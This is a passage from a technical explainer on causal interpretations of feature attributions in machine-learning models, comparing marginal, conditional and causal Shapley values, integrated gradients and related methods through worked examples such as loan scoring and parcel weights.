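The random draw breaks the correlation between input i and the others, which keep their original values. The analyst only needs to choose inputs and observe outputs, so the method works without access to a network's weights. The paper tested it on several standard kinds of classifier, but not on neural networks, and left inputs without a clear meaning, such as pixels, to future work.

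In one test, they trained classifiers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, once with gender as an input and once without. For a decision tree, the correlation between gender and the prediction hardly changed, from 0.213 with gender to 0.215 without it. Their measure of disparity between men and women rose from 0.302 to 0.377. But the influence of gender fell from 0.023 to zero, where 0.023 means that randomly replacing gender changed about 2% of predictions. The zero is guaranteed, because a classifier cannot respond to an input it doesn't have. The test is informative because the correlations failed to show the difference between the two classifiers.

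A model can treat women and men unequally even if its attribution for gender is zero. In the income classifier that did receive gender, marital status had more influence than gender on the disparity between men and women. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) distinguish direct discrimination, which is a direct causal effect of a protected attribute such as gender on the decisions, from induced discrimination, which is a change in the influence of other features associated with that attribute. Using SHAP as one of their measures, they found that leading methods for training fair models can cause induced discrimination. An auditor who sets inputs can look for both kinds but has to examine every field, not just the protected one.

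Changing one field at a time can also miss inputs that matter. Datta and colleagues imagine a classifier that approves only people who are both old and on a high income. For someone young with a low income, changing either entry alone makes no difference, although changing both would. In the census data, more than half of the 19,537 people had no single input whose replacement could change their classification. Datta and colleagues therefore replace groups of inputs together and use the Shapley value to divide the effects among the individual inputs. They randomize the fields in a group and keep the rest, while Janzing and colleagues do the reverse, but averaging over all orders gives the same scores. If the two features are independent and each condition holds for half the population, the young person with a low income gets a score of −⅛ for each feature.

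In one example, a classifier placed a 23-year-old man in the low-income group despite his capital gains of $14,344. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was responsible. The Shapley values attributed this result mainly to his marital status, his family relationship (the census listed him as a child of the household) and his education. These values explain the classifier's output and do not show whether getting married would raise his actual income.

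### The average causal effect

Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked about one input at a time, over the whole range of values that it can take. They define the average causal effect of setting input i to α as

ACEᵢ(α) = E[Y given do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ.

The first term is the interventional expectation, the average output when input i is set to α in every case. Plotted against α, it is the partial dependence curve. The baseline is the average height of that curve when α is drawn uniformly between the input's lowest and highest values. A positive score therefore means that this value of the input produces a higher output than its other possible values do on average.

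The choice of a uniform distribution affects the scores. If incomes in the bank's data range from zero to £500,000, the baseline gives £450,000 as much weight as £30,000, although hardly any applicant earns £450,000. A score for our applicant's income would then compare her mostly with very high earners. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow an analyst who knows more about the likely interventions to use another distribution, or a single meaningful value, as the baseline.

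They justify their calculation differently from Janzing and colleagues, by assuming that inputs may share hidden causes but do not cause each other, so that setting one leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. This is plausible for pixels but not for income and savings. The assumption is unnecessary if we distinguish real-world features from the network's inputs, because the income field never affects the savings field.

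Calculating the interventional expectation directly means running the whole training set through the network for each value of α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate it instead. Let μ be the vector of average inputs, with α in position i. They expand f around μ up to the second order and take the average. The first-order terms disappear, because deviations from an average cancel out, and the result is

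E[Y given do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ · Σⱼ Σₖ [∂²f(μ)/∂xⱼ∂xₖ] · Cov(xⱼ, xₖ).

Covariances involving input i are zero, since that input is now a constant. The others come from the training data. A further shortcut avoids computing every second derivative. For a network with four hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, it cut the time for one calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04 seconds. The method then fits a polynomial to the results for several values of α, which gives a score for any other value almost immediately.

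The approximation assumes smooth activation functions, and ReLU is not smooth. A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The correction is then zero, which leaves only f(μ), the output at the average input, and this can be a poor estimate of the average output. If a single ReLU unit receives −3 half the time and 1 half the time, its average output is ½, but its output at the average input, −1, is 0.

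Their first experiment did use ReLU units, in a network that sorts iris flowers into three species by petal and sepal length and width. If they applied the formula as they describe it, the curves show how the network responds to an average flower with one measurement changed. The curves still looked sensible, and they agreed with a decision tree trained on the same data. Short, narrow petals favoured one species, medium petals another and large petals the third.

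In the second experiment, Chattopadhyay and colleagues generated sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were all close to 1 in one class and all close to −1 in the other, and the rest were noise. A recurrent network learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. The average causal effects were positive for the first two numbers and zero for the third, but integrated gradients gave all three positive scores. To find out which method was right, they replaced each of the three numbers in turn with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 classifications, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none.

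They concluded that the network ignored the third number and that correlations between the inputs had distorted its integrated gradients score. The replacement test could have missed an effect, because it counts only changes of class, and an output can change without changing the class. Even replacing the first number changed only about 0.2% of the classes. The correlation explanation is also doubtful. Integrated gradients don't use the data's distribution once the network is trained, and they give zero to any input on which the function does not depend. A positive score for the third number, if computed accurately, therefore means that the output responds to it somewhere between the reference input and the sequence. Both methods may have correctly measured the effects of different interventions.

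For the flight network described earlier, the average causal effects were more informative than integrated gradients. The researchers examined a landing on a slippery runway, where the pilot could not brake in time, and asked what influenced the network's prediction of sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. Acceleration, pitch and roll during the preceding seven seconds had strong effects, whereas a normal flight showed no such pattern. These findings agreed with the flight recorder's report on the incident, which suggests that the network picked up something real.

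The best check used a network whose inputs had a known role. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained an image generator with ten inputs for choosing the digit and ten for varying its appearance. Each digit input had positive effects on the pixels where that digit appears. Two of the other inputs seemed to control rotation and size, and the remaining eight had no visible effect. The images produced after each intervention confirmed these findings.

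The method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues requires access to the network's structure and weights. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, avoid this requirement by studying a black-box model as an epidemiologist studies a population. They collect inputs and outputs, designate one input as the treatment, and estimate its average effect with standard statistical methods that reweight the data. Unmeasured confounding is hardly a concern, since anyone who has recorded all the inputs has recorded every possible confounder. But the methods also assume that each value of the treatment can occur alongside any values of the other inputs. This is false in the example where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and no amount of recorded data can show which one the function uses. However, Khademi and Honavar suppose that the analyst can submit chosen inputs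 to the model, and submitting (0, 1) would show which one it uses.

### Whether one feature's score should depend on another's value

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had a more general complaint about existing attribution methods. They point out that a gradient is an individual causal effect for a very small intervention:

∂f/∂xᵢ = lim (ε → 0) of [y_{xᵢ = uᵢ+ε}(u) − y(u)] / ε,

where u is the input under study. A saliency map is therefore causal on their account too, but each pixel's score also depends on the values of the other pixels in that image, and they call this a bias.

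Their illustration is f(a, b) = ab with the reference input (2, 2). Integrated gradients give a the score

(a − 2) · ∫₀¹ [2 + t(b − 2)] dt = (a − 2)(b + 2)/2.

At (3, 5) this is 3.5, and at (3, 100) it is 51. Chattopadhyay and colleagues find the difference misleading, since a is 3 and the reference input is the same in both cases. They write that the change in the output is due entirely to b.

They are right about the change from (3, 5) to (3, 100), in which only b moves. But the scores compare each input with (2, 2), and in both of those comparisons a moves as well. We can split each comparison into the effect of changing a alone, the effect of changing b alone and a remainder:

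| Input | Total change from f(2, 2) | a alone | b alone | Remainder | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 11 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| (3, 100) | 296 | 2 | 196 | 98 | 51 | 245 |

The remainder is the interaction, the part of the output change that appears only when both inputs change. Integrated gradients assigns half of it to each input, so a's attribution is 2 + 1.5 in the first row and 2 + 49 in the second.

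The interaction is a real property of the function. At (3, 5), setting a back to 2 lowers the output from 15 to 10. At (3, 100), it lowers the output from 300 to 200. Someone deciding whether to change a would want to know this, and a score that was the same in both cases would not show it. Raising a from 2 to 3 increases the output by 2 when b is 2 and by 100 when b is 100, and the score of 51 is the average of these two effects. The equal split of the interaction is a convention, and someone could reasonably choose another, but the effects it averages are real.

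The average causal effect measures how a feature affects the output across a population. If both features average 2 in the data and the middle of each range is also 2, setting a to 3 for everyone gives an average output of 6, against a baseline of 4. The score is therefore 2, whatever the value of b in a particular input. This is correct for the population but gives little information about the input (3, 100). The disagreement is between a population effect and an individual one. An auditor who wants to know how a bank's network generally responds to income may prefer the population effect, while a refused applicant needs something closer to the individual effect.

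### One score for many interventions

A marginal Shapley value is causal in the sense that it averages the effects of interventions, but the average may not equal any one of those effects. For the classifier that approves only people who are old and have a high income, each feature of the young person with a low income scored −⅛. Setting age to "young" lowers the chance of approval by ¼ if income is left random and has no effect if income is already set to "low". No intervention in this example has an effect of −⅛. The negative score for age also does not mean that this person would be approved if the program recorded a greater age.

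A score of zero can be just as misleading. Let two independent inputs each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the output be 1 at (1, 1), 3 at (0, 0), and 0 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The average output is 1. At the input (1, 1), keeping either input alone gives ½, so the marginal Shapley value of each is

½ · (½ − 1) + ½ · (1 − ½) = 0.

Yet changing either input from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The scores are zero because the two halves of the average cancel. A nonzero marginal score guarantees that the output depends on that input somewhere, because an ignored input always scores zero. But an input that affects the output can also score zero, so an auditor cannot take a zero score as proof that a program ignores gender.

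The scores are more informative when inputs do not interact. In the network that learned the default rates exactly, savings lower the estimate by five points with or without a steady job, so both terms in the average are −2.5 and the score equals each of them. In a network with strong interactions, the score depends heavily on the weights, which come from the mathematics of dividing proceeds fairly. Datta and colleagues note that Shapley values do not reflect which interventions are possible or desirable. An applicant may be able to save more but cannot become older, and the formula averages over both kinds of change. For such cases, Datta and colleagues suggest other weightings, such as one that counts only interventions on a limited number of inputs. To assess a single proposed change, the bank can skip the averaging, enter the new values and run the network once.

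## The view that explanations must follow causal relations among real-world features

A bank employee can change one field on a form and leave the others alone, but people's circumstances rarely change one at a time. If one of the borrowers in the earlier example finds a steady job, she also becomes more likely to have savings, so the network may receive two new values instead of one. Some researchers think an attribution should count both the job's direct effect on the prediction, with her savings held fixed, and its indirect effect through her savings. On this view, an attribution is still a claim about the prediction, but the intervention happens in the world, before anyone fills in the form.

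*Causal Shapley Values* defends this view partly on the grounds that people look for causes, including distant ones, when they explain things. If a genetic marker influences a medical prediction only through other features, a method that counts only direct effects gives it no credit. People also compare what happened with what they consider normal. In Washington, D.C., 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, so the best explanation of a model's prediction of bicycle rentals there may differ between the two months even when the temperature is the same.

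### Causal Shapley values

Recall the notation in which X̃ stands for the real features and X for the inputs that copy them. Marginal Shapley values come from setting the inputs, whereas causal Shapley values come from setting the real features:

v(S) = E[Y given do(X̃_S = x_S)],

where Y is the network's output. The dropped features take the values that they would have after this intervention. Those that are effects of the features in S respond, and those that are only causes of them do not. The rest of the Shapley formula is unchanged.

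The network that learned the borrowers' default rates shows the difference. In that population, having a steady job makes people more likely to have savings, but having savings does not get anyone a job. For a borrower with both, the three definitions give:

| | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| v with neither feature kept | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| v with only savings kept | 15% | 9% | 15% |
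| v with only steady job kept | 7.5% | 6% | 6% |
| v with both kept | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Score of savings | −2.5 | −4.75 | −1.75 |
| Score of steady job | −10 | −7.75 | −10.75 |

When only savings are kept, the causal value equals the marginal value, because giving people savings doesn't change their jobs. When only the job is kept, the causal value equals the conditional value, because 80% of people with steady jobs have savings whether we observe the job or provide it.

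We can split each score into direct and indirect effects. Suppose that the features in S are already set, feature i comes next, and the features in C are still free. Setting i does two things. It replaces Xᵢ with xᵢ in the function, and it may change the distribution of X_C. To separate these, we add and subtract the expected output when only the first change has happened:

direct effect = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_C) given do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, Xᵢ, X_C) given do(x_S)]

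indirect effect = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_C) given do(x_S, xᵢ)] − E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_C) given do(x_S)].

The direct and indirect effects sum to v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and averaging each over all orders gives the two parts of the score. When the steady job comes first, its direct effect is 7.5 − 17.5 = −10 and its indirect effect is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5. When it comes second, its direct effect is again −10, and it has no indirect effect because savings are already fixed. The job's score of −10.75 therefore consists of −10 direct and −0.75 indirect. The score for savings is entirely direct. It is smaller than the marginal score because, when the job comes first, most people already have savings by the time savings are set.

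Marginal Shapley values have no indirect part, since setting an input never changes the distribution of the other inputs.

### One function and four causal graphs

In the main example in *Causal Shapley Values*, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂, which ignores its first input. Both features average zero, and the average of X₂ among cases with X₁ = x₁ is αx₁. Four different causal graphs could produce exactly the same distribution of the two features:

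- In the chain, X₁ causes X₂. X₁ might be the season and X₂ the temperature, in a model of bicycle rentals.
- In the fork, X₂ causes X₁. X₂ might be the season and X₁ the temperature, in a model of hotel bookings.
- In the confounder graph, a hidden factor causes both. A genetic predisposition might lead to both obesity and sleep apnoea.
- In the cycle, each feature affects the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may also do.

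Let α = 0.5, β = 2, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The prediction is 6 and the average prediction is 0, so the two scores must add up to 6. In all the methods, v is 6 when x₂ is kept, with or without x₁. The methods differ in the value of v when only x₁ is kept. If that value is 0, then x₁ adds nothing in either order, and the scores for (x₁, x₂) are (0, 6). If it is βαx₁ = 2, then x₁ adds 2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, and averaging over the two orders gives (1, 5). If x₁ must also come first, the scores are (2, 4).

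| | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Conditional | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Causal | (1, 5) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Asymmetric causal | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) |

The marginal and conditional rows are constant because neither definition uses the graph. The conditional scores are wrong as causal claims under the fork and the confounder, where changing X₁ would not change X₂. Causal Shapley values give x₁ credit, all of it indirect, only under the chain and the cycle, where changing X₁ does change X₂.

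The last two rows use asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019. Their method averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They kept the conditional expectation, so their version gives the same result for a confounder and a cycle, and wrongly gives x₁ a point under the confounder. Combining their restriction on orders with the causal definition of v corrects this.

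Under the chain, one causal version still gives the season 1 and the other gives it 2. *Causal Shapley Values* lets the choice between them depend on the context. According to some psychological theories, people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which favours averaging over all orders. According to others, people mostly credit or blame the first cause in a sequence of events.

Asymmetric Shapley values have a weakness: they can change when an analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Suppose a network computes exclusive or on two independent coin tosses. When the output is 1, each input scores ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from X₁ to X₂, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and ½. The arrow forces x₁ to come first, and knowing x₁ alone leaves the expected output at ½, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores the full ½. Ordinary causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each, which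 makes them safer when the analyst is unsure whether a weak causal link exists.

The paper's analysts tested the method on two years of bicycle rentals in Washington, using a model made of decision trees rather than a neural network. They assumed that the season affects the weather, but did not specify how the weather variables affect each other. They compared 10 October with 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13°C on both days and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values explained both predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature, while the asymmetric values emphasized the season. The causal values gave weight to both temperature and season, and their explanations differed between the two days. The analysts consider this the most natural result, but they did not ask users which explanation they preferred, and they call for studies that do.

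A second test did use a neural network, one with five hidden units that separated people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment from healthy people. The features depended on each other only weakly, and the marginal and causal values were quite similar. The dispute therefore matters most when features are strongly related.

### Total and direct effects in plots

Partial dependence plots raise the same question for a whole range of values. *Causal Dependence Plots* adds the prediction as one more variable to a causal model of the real features, and then plots what happens to it under different interventions. Its first example has three variables: parental income P, school funding F and a graduate's starting salary. The equations are

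F = 2P³ + noise

salary = F − P² + noise.

Suppose that a network has learned the salary equation perfectly, so its prediction is F − P². For a graduate with P = 1 and F = 2.1, it predicts 1.1. What would it have predicted if P had been 0.5? The observed values imply that this graduate's noise term for school funding is 0.1. With P = 0.5, school funding would have been 2 × 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.35. There are three ways to use this number:

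| | P entered | F entered | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | |
| Natural direct effect | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.85 | +0.75 |
| Natural indirect effect | 1 | 0.35 | −0.65 | −1.75 |
| Total effect | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.1 | −1 |

The direct effect keeps school funding at its observed value, while the total effect lets it respond to P. Here the two effects have opposite signs. A total dependence plot repeats the total-effect calculation for many values of P and many graduates, and averages the results. A natural direct dependence plot does the same with the direct-effect calculation, which makes it identical to a partial dependence plot.

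None of these plots shows what determines actual salaries unless the model has learned the right equation. In the paper, a random forest fitted to data from this example gave predictions that rose with P over a range in which the direct effect of P on actual salary was negative. A linear model's direct dependence on P is a straight line, but its total dependence is curved because the actual relation between P and F is curved.

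### Causes of the real outcome

Causal Shapley values require an analyst to run the model on chosen inputs. Nobody can do that when the quantity of interest is a real outcome, such as whether a company's customers stay. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, extend the method to such cases. Their do-Shapley values use

v(S) = E[Y given do(x_S)],

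where Y can be either a real outcome or a prediction. If Y is the output of a network, these are simply causal Shapley values.

Jung and colleagues show that do-Shapley values are the only scores that meet four requirements. First, the scores must add up to the effect of setting all the features. Second, a feature must score zero if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whatever else has been set. This does not require a zero score for a feature that affects Y only through other features, because setting that feature does change Y. Third, two features with the same effects must get the same score. Fourth, the sum of the scores for any group of features must approximate the effect of setting that group as closely as possible in a weighted least-squares sense.

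For a real outcome, an analyst must estimate v from records. Jung and colleagues prove that this is possible if no feature is connected to any of its direct effects by a chain of hidden common causes. They tested their estimators on simulated data with the outcome 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ + noise, under three causal graphs. For their most robust estimator, the rank correlations with the true do-Shapley values were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93. For conditional Shapley values, they were −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. These results show that someone who reads conditional values as causal contributions can rank the features nearly backwards. They are not evidence that the estimator of conditional values failed, because those values measure a different quantity.

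Dominik Janzing and Patrick Blöbaum, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier argued for using marginal Shapley values to explain a program. The two positions are consistent because the earlier argument was only about a program's inputs. Do-Shapley values equal marginal ones when the real-world features, like the program's inputs, do not affect each other.

### What a feature adds and what it inherits

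A feature's total effect can include influence that it only passes on from other features. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, illustrate this with three trains. A delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. C would have been less late if B had arrived on time, but part of B's delay came from A. Janzing and colleagues define B's intrinsic contribution as the part of C's delay that comes from the delay B itself added.

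The method writes every feature as a function of the background variables U, one for each feature, and asks how much of the variation in the output each one accounts for. Given a group T of background variables that are already known, the contribution of feature j is

Var(E[Y given U_T, Uⱼ]) − Var(E[Y given U_T]).

One can then average over all groups with the Shapley weights. Take f = 2x₂ again, and let both features have variance 1. Under the chain, X₂ = 0.5X₁ + U₂, so the output is X₁ + 2U₂. Its variance is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, of which X₁ contributes a quarter and X₂ three quarters. Under the fork, X₂ contributes all of the variance. These shares describe variation across a population, whereas the scores above describe a single prediction.

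For train B, the corresponding intervention would keep the delay inherited from A and replace the delay that B adds with a new random draw from its usual distribution, rather than fix B's total delay at a value. Janzing and colleagues regard this as one of several legitimate notions of influence. Under this notion, if three people each add a section to a document in turn, the last person contributes only her own section, even though she could have rewritten the whole document.

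Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, apply this method to trained networks. They assume that the causal graph has no cycles and no hidden common causes. The graph and the data are still not enough for the Shapley version, because different structural equations can produce the same data but different intrinsic contributions. They therefore fit a generative model of the features, also assuming that the features determine the background variables. They propose a second version that averages only over orders in which causes come first and needs no structural equations.

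They tested both versions on networks trained on synthetic data, car fuel-consumption data and the COMPAS criminal-justice records. They had no true attributions to compare with, so they set the features that each method ranked as unimportant to zero and measured how much the output changed. A small change suggests a good ranking. On the synthetic data, both versions tied with six other methods at 1.9, and only one method did worse. On the car data, both scored 2.52, compared with 2.72 for the best other method. On COMPAS, the two versions scored 5.18 and 5.17, compared with 5.48.

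These differences are small, and the test does not match what the method is supposed to measure. Setting one input to zero while leaving the others unchanged reveals that input's direct effect on the network, but cannot show whether its influence was intrinsic or inherited. Saha and colleagues were also reassured that one synthetic feature scored almost zero, because it affects the true outcome only through two others. But acting indirectly does not imply a low intrinsic contribution. In the chain above, X₁ affects the output only through X₂ and still contributes a quarter of the variance.

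### Causal integrated gradients

Shapley values that use a causal graph are slow to compute, because they require samples from a new distribution for every group of features. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, adapt integrated gradients, which are faster. Let t run from 0 to 1 along the line from the reference input to the input under study. Their method divides the movement of each feature into a part predicted from its causes and a remainder:

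xᵢ = cᵢ(causes of xᵢ) + hᵢ(t).

A feature keeps the credit for its own remainder and gets credit for the movement that it produces in its direct effects:

Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(dhᵢ/dt) dt + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dt) dt.

The first term is the direct effect and the sum is the indirect effect. For f = 2x₂ under the chain, with (0, 0) as the reference, x₁ = 2t and x₂ = 3t. The cause, x₁, predicts 0.5 × 2t = t of the movement in x₂, leaving 2t. The score is therefore 2 × 2 = 4 for x₂ and 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 for x₁. This is the (2, 4) pattern of asymmetric Shapley values, in which the original cause gets all the credit for the indirect effect. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates credit on such causes and may give too little to the features in between.

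The first experiment compared several methods on simulated data with known causal effects. For features without causes of their own, the rankings from the new method, causal integrated gradients, matched the true effects on the prediction almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values came close. Conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did considerably worse. The new method also cut computing time from hours to minutes.

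The other two tests used neural networks and thousands of genes. In simulated cells, the method was the best at finding the transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) that drove the simulation. The last test used real blood cells, some of them treated with interferon-β, a protein involved in the immune response, and a network predicted which cells had been treated. Although the causal graph, taken from a database of published findings, was only approximate, the method ranked the regulators that respond to interferon-β higher than the other two methods did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. The other two gave higher ranks to the genes whose activity had changed most.

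In all of these tests, methods score higher for finding causes early in the graph, which this method was built to do. The results show that it finds them efficiently, even with an imperfect graph, but they don't show whether an explanation of a network should identify such causes at all.

### Credit for a feature that the network ignores

Under the chain, these methods give x₁ a score of 1 or 2 even though the function never uses it. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method violates the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that the model does not use. This is a serious problem for some users, such as an auditor who might conclude that a bank's network uses gender when the network does not receive it in any form that affects the output.

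In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) make the objection in terms of the network's own causal diagram. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so no input can affect the output through another. They conclude that a method applied after training can find only direct effects in the network. To give the network indirect effects to explain, they add connections between inputs that match the causal graph of the real features. They train these connections so that the network computes, for example, a person's education from her socioeconomic status. Because this changes the network, it doesn't help explain one that has already been trained without those connections.

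They also point out that causal Shapley values are not the same as causal effects, which is true even on the wider view. Under the chain, setting X₁ to 2 raises the average output by 2, but the causal Shapley value of x₁ is 1, because the formula averages this effect with the zero effect X₁ has once X₂ is fixed.

The reply to the main objection is that the indirect path lies outside the network. A steady job leads to savings, the bank records the savings, and the network responds to the record. The job therefore affects the prediction even if the network does not use the job field. Both sides can agree on this, and that retyping the field in such a network would not change the prediction. One side is explaining the network alone, and the other is explaining the network together with the people whose data it receives. Michiels and colleagues describe their method as "true to the data rather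 than to the model" and advise against using it to debug a model.

This reply seems right, but it works only if users know which system a score describes. They can't learn that from a total score of 1 for x₁, but they can from the split into direct and indirect effects, since the direct effect is 0. The split is also useful for judging fairness. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts income, where socioeconomic status should have no direct effect but may legitimately have an indirect one through education and job. An auditor needs both numbers to check this. For people who want only direct causes to get credit, Jung and colleagues propose a different solution: removing the other features from the graph before calculating the scores.

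### The need for a causal graph

Unlike the marginal view, the wider view requires the analyst to know how the real features affect each other. The four graphs in the example produce the same data, so an analyst who mistook the fork for the chain could not discover the error from records of X₁ and X₂, however many there were. The mistake would raise the causal score of x₁ from 0 to 1.

Some methods need less than a complete causal graph. *Causal Shapley Values* requires the analyst to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and say whether the features within each group are related through hidden common causes or through mutual influence. When all the features are in one group, the method gives the marginal values if they are related through hidden common causes, and the conditional values if they are related through mutual influence. Anyone who reads either kind of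 score as a claim about real features is therefore assuming a causal graph, and probably an unrealistic one. Claims only about the network's inputs don't need this assumption.

When Michiels and colleagues deliberately altered the graph, removing or reversing arrows made the results worse, but adding false arrows made almost no difference. An analyst who is unsure about an arrow may therefore do better to include it than to leave it out, at least with this method. A hidden common cause biased the size of the scores for the features it affected.

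Causal discovery programs can suggest a graph, but they often leave the direction of some arrows undecided. On a breast cancer dataset, the PC algorithm could not determine whether the size of cells affects their shape or the reverse. *Causal Dependence Plots* recommends drawing the plot for every plausible graph and showing the range. The range reflects the uncertainty about the graph, but it can be too wide to be useful. For the graduate with P = 1 and F = 2.1, reducing parental income to 0.5 lowers the predicted salary by 1 if income affects school funding, but raises it by 0.75 if income does not.

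## The view that attributions show association, not the causes of the real outcome

On the sceptical view, an attribution cannot by itself show what causes the real outcome. A network trained to predict loan default learns associations in past records, and it can use anything associated with default, whether or not that thing influences default. Even a perfectly accurate attribution may therefore show that an applicant's savings lowered the network's estimate of her risk without showing that saving more would make her less likely to default.

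Zhao illustrates the mistake with a fictional child who notices that the television forecast of rain has been right for five days and asks whether the weatherman is Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, who can get a dragon king to send rain. A network trained to predict rain would rely heavily on the forecast, so changing the forecast would change the network's prediction, but it would not change the weather.

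### Three misreadings

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that have appeared in published applied papers:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score.
- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They hold that no standard attribution method supports any of the three statements without strong assumptions about how the data arose. This seems right for the third statement, which is about the outcome. The first two are about the prediction, which depends only on the network and its input, so they don't require those assumptions, though they can be false for other reasons.

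The first claim is false when a conditional Shapley value assigns a nonzero score to a feature that the network does not use. It can also mislead when the network does use the feature. In the earlier classifier, being young received a score of −⅛, although changing age alone would not have altered the decision.

The second statement treats a score as a rate. A score is a share of the difference between this prediction and a reference, so it covers the whole distance from the reference to the input. The function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which Sarpong and Commey use to illustrate a different problem, is an example. With a reference of 0, integrated gradients give x a score of 0.993 at x = 1, but raising x from 1 to 2 adds less than 0.007 to the output. The gradient at x = 1, about 0.034, is a rate, but it still overstates the effect of that one-unit increase by a factor of five.

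The third statement can be false even when the network predicts the outcome without error.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose a network estimates the weight of a parcel's contents, y, from two inputs. The first is the weight of the whole parcel, and the second is the weight of the empty box, n:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = y.

Assume that people choose boxes without regard to the contents, so y and n are independent. The network's estimate is always right, and it depends on x₂. If a clerk enters a box weight that is 1 kg too high, the estimate falls by 1 kg. But a heavier box does not make the contents lighter, and the box weight alone gives no information about the contents. It is useful because it removes noise from the other input. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

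Let the contents and the box each weigh 1 kg or 2 kg, with all four combinations equally common. A parcel that weighs 3 kg in a 2 kg box has 1 kg of contents, against an average of 1.5 kg, so the scores have to divide a difference of −0.5:

| | Whole parcel | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | −0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Causal Shapley value | −0.25 | −0.25 |

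All three definitions give credit to the box. The marginal one gives it all the credit because 3 kg is exactly the average parcel weight. Accounting for the causal relations among the features does not remove the box's credit. Putting the contents in a heavier box leaves the estimate unchanged, since both inputs rise together, but the causal Shapley value also counts the order in which the parcel's weight is fixed first.

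Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for what many popular methods do in a problem of this kind. It has two classes and two features, with a Gaussian distribution in each class. The second feature is unrelated to the class, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. If the correlation is c and the two features have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

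w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂.

When the two features have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, the weight of the unrelated feature (the suppressor) is −0.8 times that of the informative one. Wilming and colleagues found that most of the methods they studied gave the suppressor a nonzero score. One version of the Shapley value gave it a score of zero, but Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that this holds only for that example and a particular approximation.

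*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that attribution methods cannot answer questions about confounding, and that changing a suppressor can have no effect on the real outcome. Features that are effects of the outcome pose a similar problem. Treating a symptom of a genetic condition may change a model's output, but the patient will still have the condition.

The nonzero score for the box is still correct as a claim about the prediction. An error in that field spoils the estimate, which the parcel company would want to know, and a score of zero would hide this. The result of Wilming and colleagues shows that the score should not be read as evidence that the box matters for the contents. They also complain that nobody has formally stated the problem that explanation methods should solve. That omission matters here because the same score is right if the problem is to explain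 the prediction and wrong if it is to identify what matters for the contents.

### Collider bias and cc-Shapley values

Martin and Haufe trace suppression to colliders. A collider is a variable caused by two others, as a parcel's total weight is determined by the weights of its contents and its box. The two causes may be unrelated in the population, but they become related among cases where the collider has the same value. For example, among parcels that weigh 3 kg, a heavier box always means lighter contents.

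Their main example is a blood glucose test for diabetes. The patient has eaten breakfast against the doctor's instructions, and the reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

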